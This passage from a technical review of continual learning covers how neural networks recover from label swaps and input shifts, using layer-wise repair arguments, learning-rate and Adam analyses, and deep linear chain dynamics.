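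where the two *w*'s are the unit's output weights for the two labels. This signal is strongest for the units that best distinguish zeros from nines. If such a unit favours "zero", the update weakens its response to the image. Yet the unit was working correctly, and exchanging the output rows would have used it as it was. If it also helped to recognise sixes or eights, the network may get worse at those too.

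The contribution of each layer can be worked out for a single small update. Let $e = p - y$ be the error, *h* the hidden activations, and *D* a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active hidden unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Leaving out the biases, an update on image *x* changes the network's scores on that image by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx -\alpha\left(\lVert h\rVert^2\, e + \lVert x\rVert^2\, W_2 D W_2^{\top} e\right)$$

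The first term comes from the last layer and the second from the first layer. The split between them depends on the size of the image, the activations and the output weights, not on which layer needs repair. After a transposition, the last layer therefore starts adapting to scrambled features, even though its old weights would be right again once the first layer was repaired. Consistent errors can build up more in one layer than in another only over many examples.

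Even if the weights moved in a straight line to their repaired values, accuracy on the swapped labels would take time to recover. Halfway between the old output rows and the exchanged ones, the rows for "zero" and "nine" are identical, so the two labels tie on every image. Training has to remove the old difference between these rows before it can build the opposite one, and the network's depth affects how long that takes.

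A trained network benefits from its earlier learning only if it recovers faster than a network learning from scratch. For a fully connected network with random starting weights, permuted digits are exactly as hard to learn as upright ones, because shuffling the columns of a random weight matrix gives another random matrix. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a theory of very wide networks.

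### Surgical fine-tuning

*Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known study of which layers to retrain. Fine-tuning means training a trained network further on a new data set. "Surgical" fine-tuning trains only some of the layers and freezes the rest.

Their theory concerns a two-layer network with a single numerical output:

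$$f(x) = v^{\top}\phi(Bx)$$

Here $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, and the loss is the squared error. They assume that the network fits the old data perfectly, and they prove two propositions:

- **Changed inputs.** Suppose each new input is *Ax*, where *A* is an invertible matrix, and the correct output stays the same. Then the first layer $BA^{-1}$ gives zero loss. Changing only the last layer may not be enough.
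- **Changed outputs.** Suppose the inputs stay the same and each correct output is multiplied by a number *t*. Then the last layer $tv$ gives zero loss. Changing only the first layer may not be enough.

Transposing a digit permutes its pixels, and a permutation matrix is invertible, so the first proposition applies, with the repair given above. The "may not be enough" parts rest on special examples that differ from the digit streams. The example for changed inputs flips the sign of every input, which turns off all the hidden units. Transposing a digit does not do that, so retraining the last layer alone could recover some of the accuracy. The example for changed outputs sets *t* = −1 in a network that can only produce positive numbers. Swapping two labels coded as +1 and −1 also means *t* = −1, but a network using this coding must already produce both signs. In some such networks, the first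 layer can make the repair alone. If every hidden unit has a partner with the opposite output weight, exchanging the incoming weights of each pair reverses the output exactly.

The propositions prove only that suitable weights exist. In a separate theorem about training, tuning only the first layer of a linear network with one hidden unit can reach zero loss where tuning every layer does not. The new data include both old kinds of input and inputs in new directions. Full fine-tuning changes the last layer to fit the new directions, which makes the network's outputs wrong for old directions that the small new sample misses. The proof requires fewer new examples than the old data have dimensions. For MNIST that would mean fewer than 784, but the streams of Elsayed and Mahmood and of Dohare and colleagues have 5,000 and 60,000 examples per permutation.

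Lee and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned it on small sets of changed data. On 1,000 new images with severe corruptions such as blur and noise, tuning only the first block of layers worked best, giving 82.8% accuracy compared with 79.9% for tuning all layers. In another test, label *y* became 9 − *y*, which swaps five pairs of labels. Tuning only the last layer worked best there, giving 93.8% compared with 85.9% for all layers.

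The second gap may be partly an artefact of the learning rates tried, which were 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 for last-layer tuning but no higher than 0.001 for tuning all layers. A network that has to reverse confident answers within 15 passes through a small data set could well benefit from larger steps.

A cleaner test added noise to the weights of one part of the network, then retrained different parts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

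| Layers retrained | Noise in first block | Noise in last layer |
|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 37.4 |
| Second block | 68.8 | 61.0 |
| Third block | 48.0 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 91.8 |
| All layers | 87.8 | 91.3 |

Damage to the first block was hard to repair by retraining other layers, but damage to the last layer could be repaired as easily by retraining the block just below it as by retraining the last layer itself. Retraining the whole network lowered the score by about five points when the damage was at the input and by less than one point when it was at the output.

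They expect freezing to help only when there is little new data, and on corrupted images the advantage of tuning just the first block did shrink with more training images. They did not test transposed or permuted images. Their corruptions mostly affect local texture, which the first filters of a convolutional network process. Transposition would require changes to filters throughout the network, so the first-block result probably doesn't extend to it.

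### Later tests of layer choice

Later work supports the general pattern but not a fixed rule. The system in *GeneralizeFormer* (2025) generates new layer weights for each shift. These differed from the original weights mainly in the lowest layers for input shifts, and more in the higher layers for output shifts. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) tested how networks that approximate solutions to physical equations adapt to objects with new shapes. Retraining only the output layer and the normalization settings, 0.05% of the weights, was no better than training from scratch. Retraining all the weights worked best, even with only 1,000 new examples.

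Two studies examined online adaptation without labels, in which the network trains on signals derived from its own predictions. Lee and colleagues compared resetting the weights after each image with letting the changes accumulate. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, tuning all layers worked best with resets, giving 71.7% accuracy against 69.0% for tuning the first layer. Without resets, tuning the first layer gave 75.4% and tuning all layers gave 69.7%. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, tuning all layers without resets reduced accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while tuning the first block raised it to 49.0%.

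Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues (2024), in *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation*, found that the best block to train depended on the shift and the training signal. Training only the best block gave an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 53.6% for all blocks and 43.5% for only the worst. These differences are larger than usual because the researchers chose shifts for their clear effects and identified the best block afterwards, using the true labels.

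Sahoo and colleagues also tested a rule from Lee and colleagues that gives a larger learning rate to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. In a small network, the rule did better than tuning every layer but slightly worse on average than not adapting. Much of the damage in such experiments probably comes from training on wrongly guessed labels, which matters less in a stream that supplies true labels.

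### From addition to subtraction, and to relabelled sums

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, November 2026) comes closer to comparing the two exact repairs directly. They trained networks to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, modulo 31, which is clock arithmetic with 31 hours. The networks have 31 input units for *a* and 31 for *b*, one for each number from 0 to 30, followed by two hidden layers of 256 units and 31 outputs, one for each possible answer. After 20,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on addition, they retrained the whole network on a new target and counted the epochs until it got 90% of held-out pairs right.

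The table compares two kinds of trained network, with results averaged over five runs. In the "concentrated" kind, which ordinary training produces, about 84 of the 256 units in the first hidden layer were nearly unused. In the "distributed" kind, a change to the learning rule had kept all 256 in use.

| New target (modulo 31) | Concentrated | Distributed | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* + 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
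| *a* + *b* with randomly permuted answers | 560 | 464 | 1,308 |
| *a* − *b* | 652 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| *b* − *a* | 528 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| *a* × *b* | 1,940 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

The first two targets only rename the answers, so exchanging output rows would repair the network exactly. Both kinds of network learned these targets 2.3 to 6.6 times faster than a new network did.

Subtraction has an exact repair in the input weights, although Sager and colleagues describe it as a target that needs new hidden features. Subtracting *b* is the same as adding −*b*, so the addition network would subtract perfectly if the input weights for *b* and 31 − *b* were swapped. As with transposition, making the swap twice restores the original weights. The swap moves 30 of the 31 columns for *b*, or 7,680 weights. The repair for randomly permuted answers moves about the same number, in about 30 rows of 256. Subtraction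 still took somewhat longer to learn than the permuted answers when training started from the concentrated network, and about three times as long from the distributed one, so the position of the necessary change mattered more than the number of weights in it.

The distributed network learned subtraction no faster than a new network, although a perfect repair was available. The concentrated network was faster largely because it had spare units. Removing these nearly unused units left its accuracy on addition intact but increased the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. It did not slow learning of either renamed target. Gradient descent seems to have mostly built new features in the spare units instead of rearranging the old features.

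The number of moved weights doesn't explain the difference between the two renamed targets either. Adding 7 renames all 31 answers, yet it took less than half as long to learn as the random permutation. This is probably because these networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, so adding 7 is a single rotation, while a random permutation has no such pattern. Multiplication shares little structure with addition, and earlier training on addition made it slower to learn.

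### What carries over to a stream

These epoch counts cannot be converted into recovery times for a stream. Each epoch was one update on about 577 training pairs, so a network that took 204 epochs had seen each pair 204 times, instead of once as in a stream. The finding that output repairs are easier to learn than input repairs may still apply to a stream, as may the finding that an exact repair can exist without helping.

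Single-pass streams also show that networks often change more than a label shift requires. Elsayed and Mahmood point out that when all the labels are permuted, a learner can adapt by changing only its last layer. A learner that keeps its features should do better with each new permutation, because the features improve with more data. On a stream of letters and digits with 47 classes, a network trained with Adam hardly improved, which they attribute to the network forgetting and relearning its features. Some of the low accuracy is unavoidable, because the last layer has to be relearned for each permutation, which lasts only 2,500 examples, or about 53 per class. But methods that protect useful weights kept improving on the same stream, so part of Adam's low accuracy was avoidable.

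*Learning to Forget* (2026) used the same kind of stream to test weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at each step and so erases old associations. When each weight in the last layer had its own adaptive decay rate, online accuracy was 80.7%. Extending the adaptive decay to every layer gave 53.5%, and plain gradient descent with a fixed decay gave 33.5%. This suggests that concentrating forgetting in the layer that needs it helps, although the all-layer version also relied on a formula derived for linear models. When 24 of the 47 classes kept their labels throughout, the last-layer version reached 84.1%.

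The exact repair also helps explain why Elsayed and Mahmood expect a learner to overwrite its features after an input permutation. The old first-layer weights are useless in their old positions, and gradient descent cannot directly move them to new ones. The layers above could in principle stay as they are. In Elsayed and Mahmood's network, which has hidden layers of 300 and 150 units, those upper layers hold 46,500 weights, about a sixth of the total.

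A label shift requires a smaller change to the network than an input shift, but may cause more forgetting. *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning* (2026) trained a "student" network on the answers of a "teacher" network while gradually changing one part of the teacher. The student forgot more when the teacher's output layer changed than when its input or hidden layers did. With digits, the old and new labels also conflict, which is another reason to expect more forgetting after a label shift.

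A mild input shift may cause more forgetting than a drastic one. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) varied the similarity of two tasks' features separately from the similarity of their output layers. When the output layers were identical, peak forgetting did not fall steadily as the features became more alike. According to *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024), earlier studies of linear models found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity. If that holds for digit images, training on transposed digits could cause more forgetting than training on randomly permuted ones, because transposed digits resemble upright ones closely enough to use many of the same features.

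## How does the learning rate set recovery time?

A larger learning rate lets a network recover sooner from an abrupt shift, but also makes the recovered network more sensitive to label noise. In online linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, simple formulas give the size of both effects.

### A weight that jumps

Take a single input *x* that averages zero and has variance *v*. The label is $y = w^*x + \epsilon$, where $w^*$ is the true weight and $\epsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The learner predicts $wx$, and its loss is half the squared error, so one gradient step is

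$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(y - wx)\,x$$

Let $d = w - w^*$ be the error in the weight. Substituting the formula for *y* gives

$$d \leftarrow (1-\alpha x^2)\,d + \alpha\,\epsilon x$$

The noise averages to zero and $x^2$ averages to *v*. The mean error after *t* examples is therefore

$$E[d_t] = (1-\alpha v)^t\, d_0$$

If the true weight jumps between two examples, $d_0$ is roughly the size of the jump. The number of examples that shrink the mean error by a factor *F* is

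$$t = \frac{\ln F}{-\ln(1-\alpha v)} \approx \frac{\ln F}{\alpha v}$$

With many inputs, the formula holds separately along each direction in which the inputs vary independently, and each direction has its own *v*.

The noise never stops pushing the weight around, so the error does not settle at zero. For inputs that are always plus or minus $\sqrt v$, the long-run excess in squared prediction error, as a share of the noise variance, is

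$$\frac{\text{excess}}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\alpha v}{2-\alpha v}$$

| Input variance | Learning rate | Examples for a hundredfold reduction | Excess error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 458 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 44 | 5.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | about 46,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 4,600 | 0.05% |

Low-variance directions recover last because the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the input, so the weight on an input that barely varies receives only small corrections. An error in that weight also matters less, adding only 1% as much squared error at *v* = 0.01 as it would at *v* = 1. Recovery therefore tends to start fast and end with a long tail. A learning rate of 1 would cut the slow direction's recovery to 458 examples, but a weight on an input of plus or minus 1 would then depend only on the latest noisy label.

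The same formula describes forgetting, with *v* measured on the new data. The weights change very little along directions in which the new data barely vary, so what the network learned along those directions lasts longest.

The number of inputs also limits the learning rate. With *N* independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1 and no noise, each update multiplies the expected squared distance to the true weights by $1 - 2\alpha + \alpha^2(N+2)$. The factor is smallest at $\alpha = 1/(N+2)$, and above twice that rate the expected squared distance grows without limit. With 784 inputs, shrinking the expected squared distance a hundredfold takes about 3,600 examples even at the best constant rate. This figure does not apply directly to MNIST digits, whose pixels are neither independent nor equally variable, but it shows why theorists often measure time in examples per input.

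### Speed, noise and dynamic regret

For inputs of plus or minus 1, the update is the same as

$$w \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,w + \alpha\,yx$$

Each product *yx* is a noisy reading of the true weight, and the learner keeps an average of these readings in which older ones count less. At a learning rate of 0.01, this average is as precise as a plain average of 199 readings, and at 0.1, as one of 19. A lower learning rate therefore gives the learner a longer memory, which averages out more noise but retains more of the old weight's readings after a jump.

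Dynamic regret puts the two costs on one scale. Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, define it as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\bar\ell_t(\theta_t) - \bar\ell_t(\theta_t^*)\right]$$

Here $\bar\ell_t$ is the expected loss on the data distribution at time *t*, $\theta_t$ are the learner's weights, and $\theta_t^*$ are the best weights at that time. Ordinary regret instead compares the learner with one fixed set of weights. If labels swap halfway through the stream, no fixed weights do well on the swapped classes both before and after the swap, so a learner could match the best fixed weights without ever adapting.

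Now let the true weight jump by an amount $\Delta$ every *T* examples, in a random direction. If *T* is long enough for the learner to settle, the expected dynamic regret between two jumps is

$$\frac{1}{2(2-\alpha)}\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\alpha} + \alpha\,\sigma^2 T\right)$$

The first term is the regret from recovery and the second is the regret from noise. Their sum is smallest near $\alpha = \Delta/(\sigma\sqrt T)$, so the best constant rate is higher when jumps are larger or more frequent, and lower when labels are noisier. With $\Delta = \sigma = 1$ and a jump every 10,000 examples, the best rate is about 0.01 and the regret is about 50. A rate ten times higher or lower makes the regret roughly five times as large.

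*Adapt or Forget* (Sahu, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) restates a bound with the same structure for the wider class of problems with bowl-shaped ("strongly convex") losses. The learning rate divides the term for movement of the best weights and multiplies the term for noise. Networks don't have bowl-shaped losses, so for them the bound is only a guide.

A learner given the time of each jump could do far better than one with any constant rate. It could use a rate of 1 on the first reading after a jump, which discards the old weight, and then 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which makes the weight the average of the new readings. In the same example, its regret between jumps would be about 5 instead of 50. Changing the rate this way is difficult because the learner is not given the times of the jumps.

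### Drifting rules in statistical physics

Classifiers are harder to analyse because their outputs are not linear in the weights. Physicists have made progress by studying student networks that learn from a teacher network's answers, in the limit of a very large number of inputs. Random fluctuations average out in this limit, and a few quantities, such as the angle between the student's and teacher's weight vectors, describe how the student learns.

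Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha, in *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, study the simplest classifier, a perceptron, which has no hidden layer and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign of a weighted sum. The inputs are random, and the student sees each example once. If the angle between student and teacher is $\phi$, they disagree on a fraction $e = \phi/\pi$ of inputs. Every update adds a multiple of the input to the student's weights, with the sign of the correct label. Vicente and colleagues then worked out which multiple reduces *e* fastest. Without label noise, and relative to the current length of the weight vector, it is

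$$W = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-m^2/2\lambda^2}}{H(-m/\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda = \tan(\pi e)$$

Here *m* is the student's weighted sum divided by the length of its weight vector, counted as positive when the student's answer is right. $H(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The student barely changes after a clearly right answer, and after a clearly wrong one it takes a step roughly proportional to the size of the mistake. The scale $\lambda$ grows with the student's error rate, so the steps get larger when the student suddenly starts making more errors.

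The formula doesn't contain the speed or timing of the drift, as long as the drift is unrelated to the inputs. But it requires the student's true error rate, which a real learner cannot know. Vicente and colleagues replace that rate with a running average of recent mistakes that gives older ones less weight.

In simulations with 500 inputs, the teacher's weights jumped to an unrelated vector every 5,000 examples, without warning. The adaptive students recovered each time. A student using the plain Hebb rule, which adds a step of the same size for every example, learned the first teacher vector well but adapted poorly to later ones because its own weight vector keeps growing. Each step then turns that vector by a smaller angle, so the effective learning rate falls although the nominal rate never changes. In the limit of many inputs, the student's calculated error is about 12% by the end of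 training on the first teacher vector, 27% by the end of the second and 32% by the end of the third.

When some labels are wrong at random, the best rule largely ignores examples on which a confident student strongly disagrees with the label, because the label is more likely to be wrong than the student. A label swap produces the same kind of disagreement, so a student built for noisy labels would discount the first evidence of the swap until its estimated error rate had risen. Vicente and colleagues did not study drift and noise together.

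Under continuous random drift, the theoretical minimum error that this type of update can maintain is about $0.45\,D^{1/3}$ when the drift strength *D* is small, so reducing *D* a thousandfold reduces the error only tenfold. A learner that uses the correct label but not its own answer settles at an error of about $0.42\,D^{1/4}$, which is higher when drift is slow.

In *Supervised Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift*, Straat, Abadi and colleagues (2020) extended this kind of analysis to a network with two hidden units that learns to match the numerical outputs of a teacher network of the same shape. They trained only the first layer, in the limit of a very small learning rate, while the teacher's weights drifted at random. The error does not follow a single exponential curve, because both hidden units first learn the same rough average of the teacher and the error stays on a plateau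 until each unit specialises in one of the teacher's units.

Drift raises the error and lengthens the plateau. Above a critical drift strength, the student never specialises. This strength is 0.0615 for sigmoid-like units and 0.225 for the rectified units used in most modern networks. Both values are per unit of learning time, which is the learning rate multiplied by the number of examples and divided by the number of inputs. It follows that doubling the learning rate doubles the critical drift per example, provided the learning rate stays small. In simulations with 500 inputs and a learning rate of 0.05, at the critical drift for rectified units, the teacher's weights lose about 63% of their resemblance to their earlier values over 44,000 examples.

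Straat and colleagues did not test a sudden change in the teacher's weights. A jump to an unrelated teacher would probably start a new plateau, because each hidden unit would be equally similar to both of the new teacher's units. Recovery time would then depend on how long the hidden units take to specialise again, which the linear formula leaves out.

### Raising the rate after a shift

Fahrbach and colleagues derived a learning-rate schedule for linear regression with a moving target. They assume independent Gaussian inputs and approximate the updates by a continuous random process. For *n* weights and batches of *B* examples, the rate is

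$$\alpha_t = \min\left(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{B\,q_t}{(n+1)\,q_t + n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $q_t$ is a running estimate of the expected squared distance between the learner's weights and the best ones. A jump in the target raises $q_t$, and the rate goes up with it. As the learner catches up, $q_t$ falls and the rate shrinks, eventually in proportion to 1/*t*. The schedule minimises an upper bound on the error, so it is not guaranteed to be the best for every sequence of jumps.

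They also compared constant learning rates from 0.003 to 0.1 on a target with two weights that jumped every 100 steps. The weights' path looked most erratic at 0.1, but that rate had the lowest regret because it caught up soonest after each jump.

The learner needs to know the size of each shift to use the schedule. When that is unknown, Fahrbach and colleagues estimate it from how far the weights have recently moved. This works less well when the learning rate is very low, which is when the estimate is most needed, because the weights hardly move after a jump and the estimate stays low. Noise also moves the weights when nothing has shifted. The perceptron of Vicente and colleagues instead uses its recent mistakes, which become more frequent immediately after a jump, whatever the learning rate.

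The evidence for networks comes from a simulated medical stream, in which a small network with five hidden layers classified pancreatic cells from ten gene measurements. The mix of cell types changed three times in 600 steps. Among the starting learning rates tried with the Adam optimizer, 0.01 gave the lowest regret and 0.1 made training diverge. Resetting Adam at each change reduced regret further, but the experimenters knew when the changes came. The experiment also didn't test a change in what the labels meant.

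### Adam's outdated averages

Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings of $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second roughly the last 1,000, so the first adjusts faster after an abrupt shift.

*Adam on Local Time* (2024) analyses a gradient that stays constant for a long time and then suddenly grows. For a large jump, the first step afterwards is about $(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ times the learning rate, or 3.2 times with the usual settings. If the gradient stays at its new level, step *n* after the jump is about

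$$\frac{1-\beta_1^{\,n}}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^{\,n}}}$$

times the learning rate. This peaks at 6.6 on the twelfth step and is still 3.2 on the hundredth. Before the jump it was 1. So the outdated average of squares at first makes Adam move faster.

Adam's first steps after an abrupt change can be larger than the learning rate, which can help recovery or ruin it. In an example from *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023), Adam with default settings diverged after abrupt task changes and left most of the hidden units saturated. Updating the running average of squared gradients more quickly, and making Adam less sensitive to very small gradients, reduced the problem. *Adam on Local Time* proposes restarting Adam's step counter at each change, which brings the first step back to about 1 times the learning rate but requires knowing when the change happened. Later in the recovery, the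 steps may become too small, because the large gradients from just after the shift stay in the average for about 1,000 updates. This matters in a stream that shifts every 2,500 examples.

Sahu and colleagues compared Adam with plain gradient descent on linear regression and three harder problems, including a small network. Gradient descent tracked the target better when drift was the main source of error, and Adam did better when noise was. In their theory, Adam's disadvantage comes from outdated gradients and errors in the scaling of its steps. But the theory compares upper bounds, and a larger bound does not prove a larger error, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Increasing $\epsilon$, a small constant in the denominator of Adam's update, makes Adam more stable but can slow its adaptation.

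### Changing the length of the memory

Another approach leaves the learning rate unchanged and trains several copies of the learner on different amounts of history. *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning* (Baby, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents AWE, a method that does this for any online learner. AWE divides the stream into overlapping intervals of many lengths and starts a fresh copy at the beginning of each. The number of copies running at once grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

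After each batch, AWE trains the running copies on part of the labelled data and holds back the rest to estimate their accuracy. It first estimates accuracy on held-back data from the latest batch, then keeps doubling the period covered until the longer period gives a clearly different result. It then weights the copies' predictions by their estimated accuracy, or uses only the best copy if that appears more accurate.

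Baby and colleagues prove that after a change, at least one running copy has trained only on the new data and has seen at least a quarter of it. In the worst case, that copy therefore needs about four times as many new examples as a learner restarted exactly at the change. They also prove that, with *m* held-back examples per batch and *r* batches since the change, the accuracy of the predictor chosen from among the copies is within about $1/\sqrt{mr}$ of the best available one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither result establishes how fast a fresh network learns, and it may well learn more slowly than the old one adapts.

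AWE raised average accuracy in all 15 combinations of three data sets (satellite images, news headlines and research papers) and five base learners, by 0.13 to 3.24 percentage points. An older method of the same type lowered it in 12 of them. The shifts in these data sets come from real-world changes, and the experiments do not measure recovery time. AWE's accuracy sometimes fell briefly below the base learner's. Baby and colleagues attribute this to abrupt changes, because AWE's weights come from the previous batch and so are wrong just after a shift.

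Gerson, Routtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking*, use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. A full Kalman filter is too expensive for all the weights of a large network. Their system, AURA, therefore first learns from example streams how a few hundred numbers can control the weights that need to adapt, and then tracks only those numbers. The filter also tracks its own uncertainty, which acts as an automatic learning rate. For a single weight and inputs of plus or minus 1, the rate is

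$$\alpha_t = \frac{P_t}{P_t + \sigma^2}$$

where $P_t$ is the filter's estimate of its squared error. This is close to the schedule of Fahrbach and colleagues.

AURA was trained on gradually changing image corruptions and then tested on five abrupt ones, such as fog and pixelation, applied to CIFAR-10 photographs. Each of the 40 updates after a shift used 15 labelled images.

| Version of AURA | Error just after the shift | After 10 updates | After 20 | After 40 |
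|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the weights | 46.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| Nonlinear map to the weights | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1% | 17.7% |

At least two-thirds of the improvement came within the first 150 labelled images. The abrupt test had no competing method, so it shows that AURA recovers but not that it recovers faster than gradient descent. On gradual corruptions of the same photographs, AURA's error was 14.3%, compared with 22.4% for online gradient descent.

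In the linear case, the Kalman filter's $P_t$ depends on the amount of change assumed in the model, not on the filter's actual errors, so the learning rate stays low after an unexpected jump. Gerson and colleagues acknowledge that AURA suits gradual change best, and suggest that it may need a change detector or a temporary increase in its estimated uncertainty to handle abrupt shifts.

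## Why might depth slow recovery, or speed it up?

In a network with several layers, the gradient for each weight is multiplied by weights in the other layers. The speed of recovery therefore depends on the current size of the weights as well as on the learning rate. Even in a chain with one weight per layer, this dependence can shorten recovery or stop it.

### A chain of two or three weights

The chain multiplies its input by each weight in turn, so for an input of 1 its output *u* is the product of the weights. Suppose the chain has learned to output +1 and the target flips to −1. The loss is half the squared error. The weights follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with steps so small that the weights move continuously. Time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, so one unit is 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.01.

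With one weight, the output follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -1-u, \qquad u(t) = 2e^{-t} - 1$$

It gets to −0.9 at $t = \ln 20$, or about 3.0. With two weights *a* and *b*, the output is $u = ab$ and

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(-1-u), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(-1-u)$$

The product rule then gives $du/dt = (a^2+b^2)(-1-u)$. Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the rate $2u(-1-u)$, so their difference $d = a^2 - b^2$ never changes. Since $(a^2+b^2)^2 = d^2 + 4u^2$,

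$$\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{d^2+4u^2}\;(-1-u)$$

The square root multiplies the learning rate. It is at least 2 when the target flips, so two weights initially learn faster than one. It then falls to |*d*| as the output reaches zero. The table gives the time the output takes to go from 1 to −0.9, including for a chain of three weights, two equal to *a* and the third equal to *b*.

| $d = a^2-b^2$ | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
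|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 30 |
| 0.001 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 98 |
| 0 | 3.0 | never | never |

Depth can speed or slow recovery, depending on the balance between the layers. If *a* is larger than *b*, then $a^2$ cannot fall below *d*, so *a* keeps its sign and keeps pushing *b* down through zero. If the two are equal, they shrink together. Each one's gradient has the other as a factor, so both slow down and neither crosses zero.

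Two weights recover faster than one only when the imbalance *d* is above about 0.41, meaning *a* starts about 23% larger than *b*. For small *d*, recovery with two weights takes about $\ln(8.5/d)$, so making *d* ten times smaller adds only 2.3 to the time. With three weights, the time grows much faster as *d* shrinks, roughly as $\pi/\sqrt d$.

Depth speeds up recovery at *d* = 1 because it raises the effective learning rate. Near the target, the multiplier for two weights is $\sqrt5$, or about 2.2, so the largest stable learning rate is 2.2 times smaller than for one weight. If each chain ran at the same fraction of its largest stable rate, the times in the first row would be 3.0, 4.5 and 5.7, and depth would no longer help.

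### Deeper chains with equal weights

Now let all *L* weights equal *w*, so that $u = w^L$. Each weight changes at the rate $w^{L-1}(-1-u)$, and while *u* is positive,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = L\,w^{L-1}\,\frac{dw}{dt} = L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(-1-u)$$

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for a general target, along with the conserved difference between squared weights. With two weights, the output falls exponentially as it nears zero. With more than two, it falls only as a power of time:

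$$u \approx \left[(L-2)\,t\right]^{-L/(L-2)}$$

For four weights this is $1/(4t^2)$, and for a very deep chain it is close to $1/(Lt)$. The next table gives the time the output takes to fall from 1 to each of three levels as it approaches zero.

| Equal weights | To 0.1 | To 0.01 | To 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 3.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 4.2 | 14.9 |
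| 10 | 0.53 | 4.6 | 31 |

The chain of ten gets to 0.1 before the single weight, but takes far longer to go from 0.01 to 0.001. An experimenter who watched only the start of the recovery would conclude that depth helps. The table also makes deep chains look too fast, because it uses one learning rate for all of them. Saxe and colleagues showed that the best learning rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/*L*. With that correction, the chain of ten would take 310 units rather than 31 to get to 0.001.

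They studied how long a deep linear network takes to learn its first task. They found that depth adds only a limited delay if the learning rate is tuned, and confirmed this on MNIST with networks of up to 100 layers. But the delay is inversely proportional to the network's initial strength, the counterpart of *u* in the chain. In the middle of a reversal, a balanced network's strength is close to zero, where the delay is longest.

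### Reversal learning in deep linear networks

A deep linear network has full weight matrices but no nonlinear function between its layers. Its input-output map is a sum of modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a certain strength. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and with equal variance) and the layers are suitably aligned, each mode behaves like a separate chain of scalar weights. In reversal learning, one or more modes have to change sign.

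*Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, by Braun, Dominé and colleagues, solves the two-layer case exactly for balanced layers, meaning that $W_2^{\top}W_2 = W_1W_1^{\top}$. It proves that reversal then fails, because the strength of the reversed mode shrinks to zero and stays there. This is a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss is not at a minimum. A network with a single layer of weights does not get stuck in this way.

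In the two-weight chain, the saddle arises because there are two ways to output −1. One weight must be positive and the other negative, but either can be the negative one. Training makes *b* negative if the chain starts with *a* > *b*, and *a* negative if it starts with *a* < *b*. Weights that start equal stay equal and converge to the saddle at *a* = *b* = 0.

Braun and colleagues also taught a network the features of eight living things arranged in a family tree. Swapping two neighbours in the tree, such as the two fish, amounted to a reversal and slowed learning catastrophically. When they gave the items new features with the same tree structure, the trained network learned no faster than one with random weights of similar size.

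Swapping the labels "zero" and "nine" is the same kind of change. The score for "zero" minus the score for "nine" must change sign on every image, while the sum of the two scores and the other eight scores stay the same. The condition that Braun and colleagues derived implies that any swap of two labels leads a balanced two-layer linear network to the saddle if the network has learned ten independent outputs from whitened inputs.

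Transposing the images is a partial reversal, because every image is the sum of a part that transposition leaves unchanged and a part whose sign it flips. The network's response to the second part has to change sign. The same condition predicts a complete stall only if some combination of the outputs depends on the second part alone, which is unlikely with real digits. Transposed digits should therefore slow such a network's recovery without stopping it.

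Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the theory to layers with a uniform imbalance:

$$W_2^{\top}W_2 - W_1W_1^{\top} = \lambda I$$

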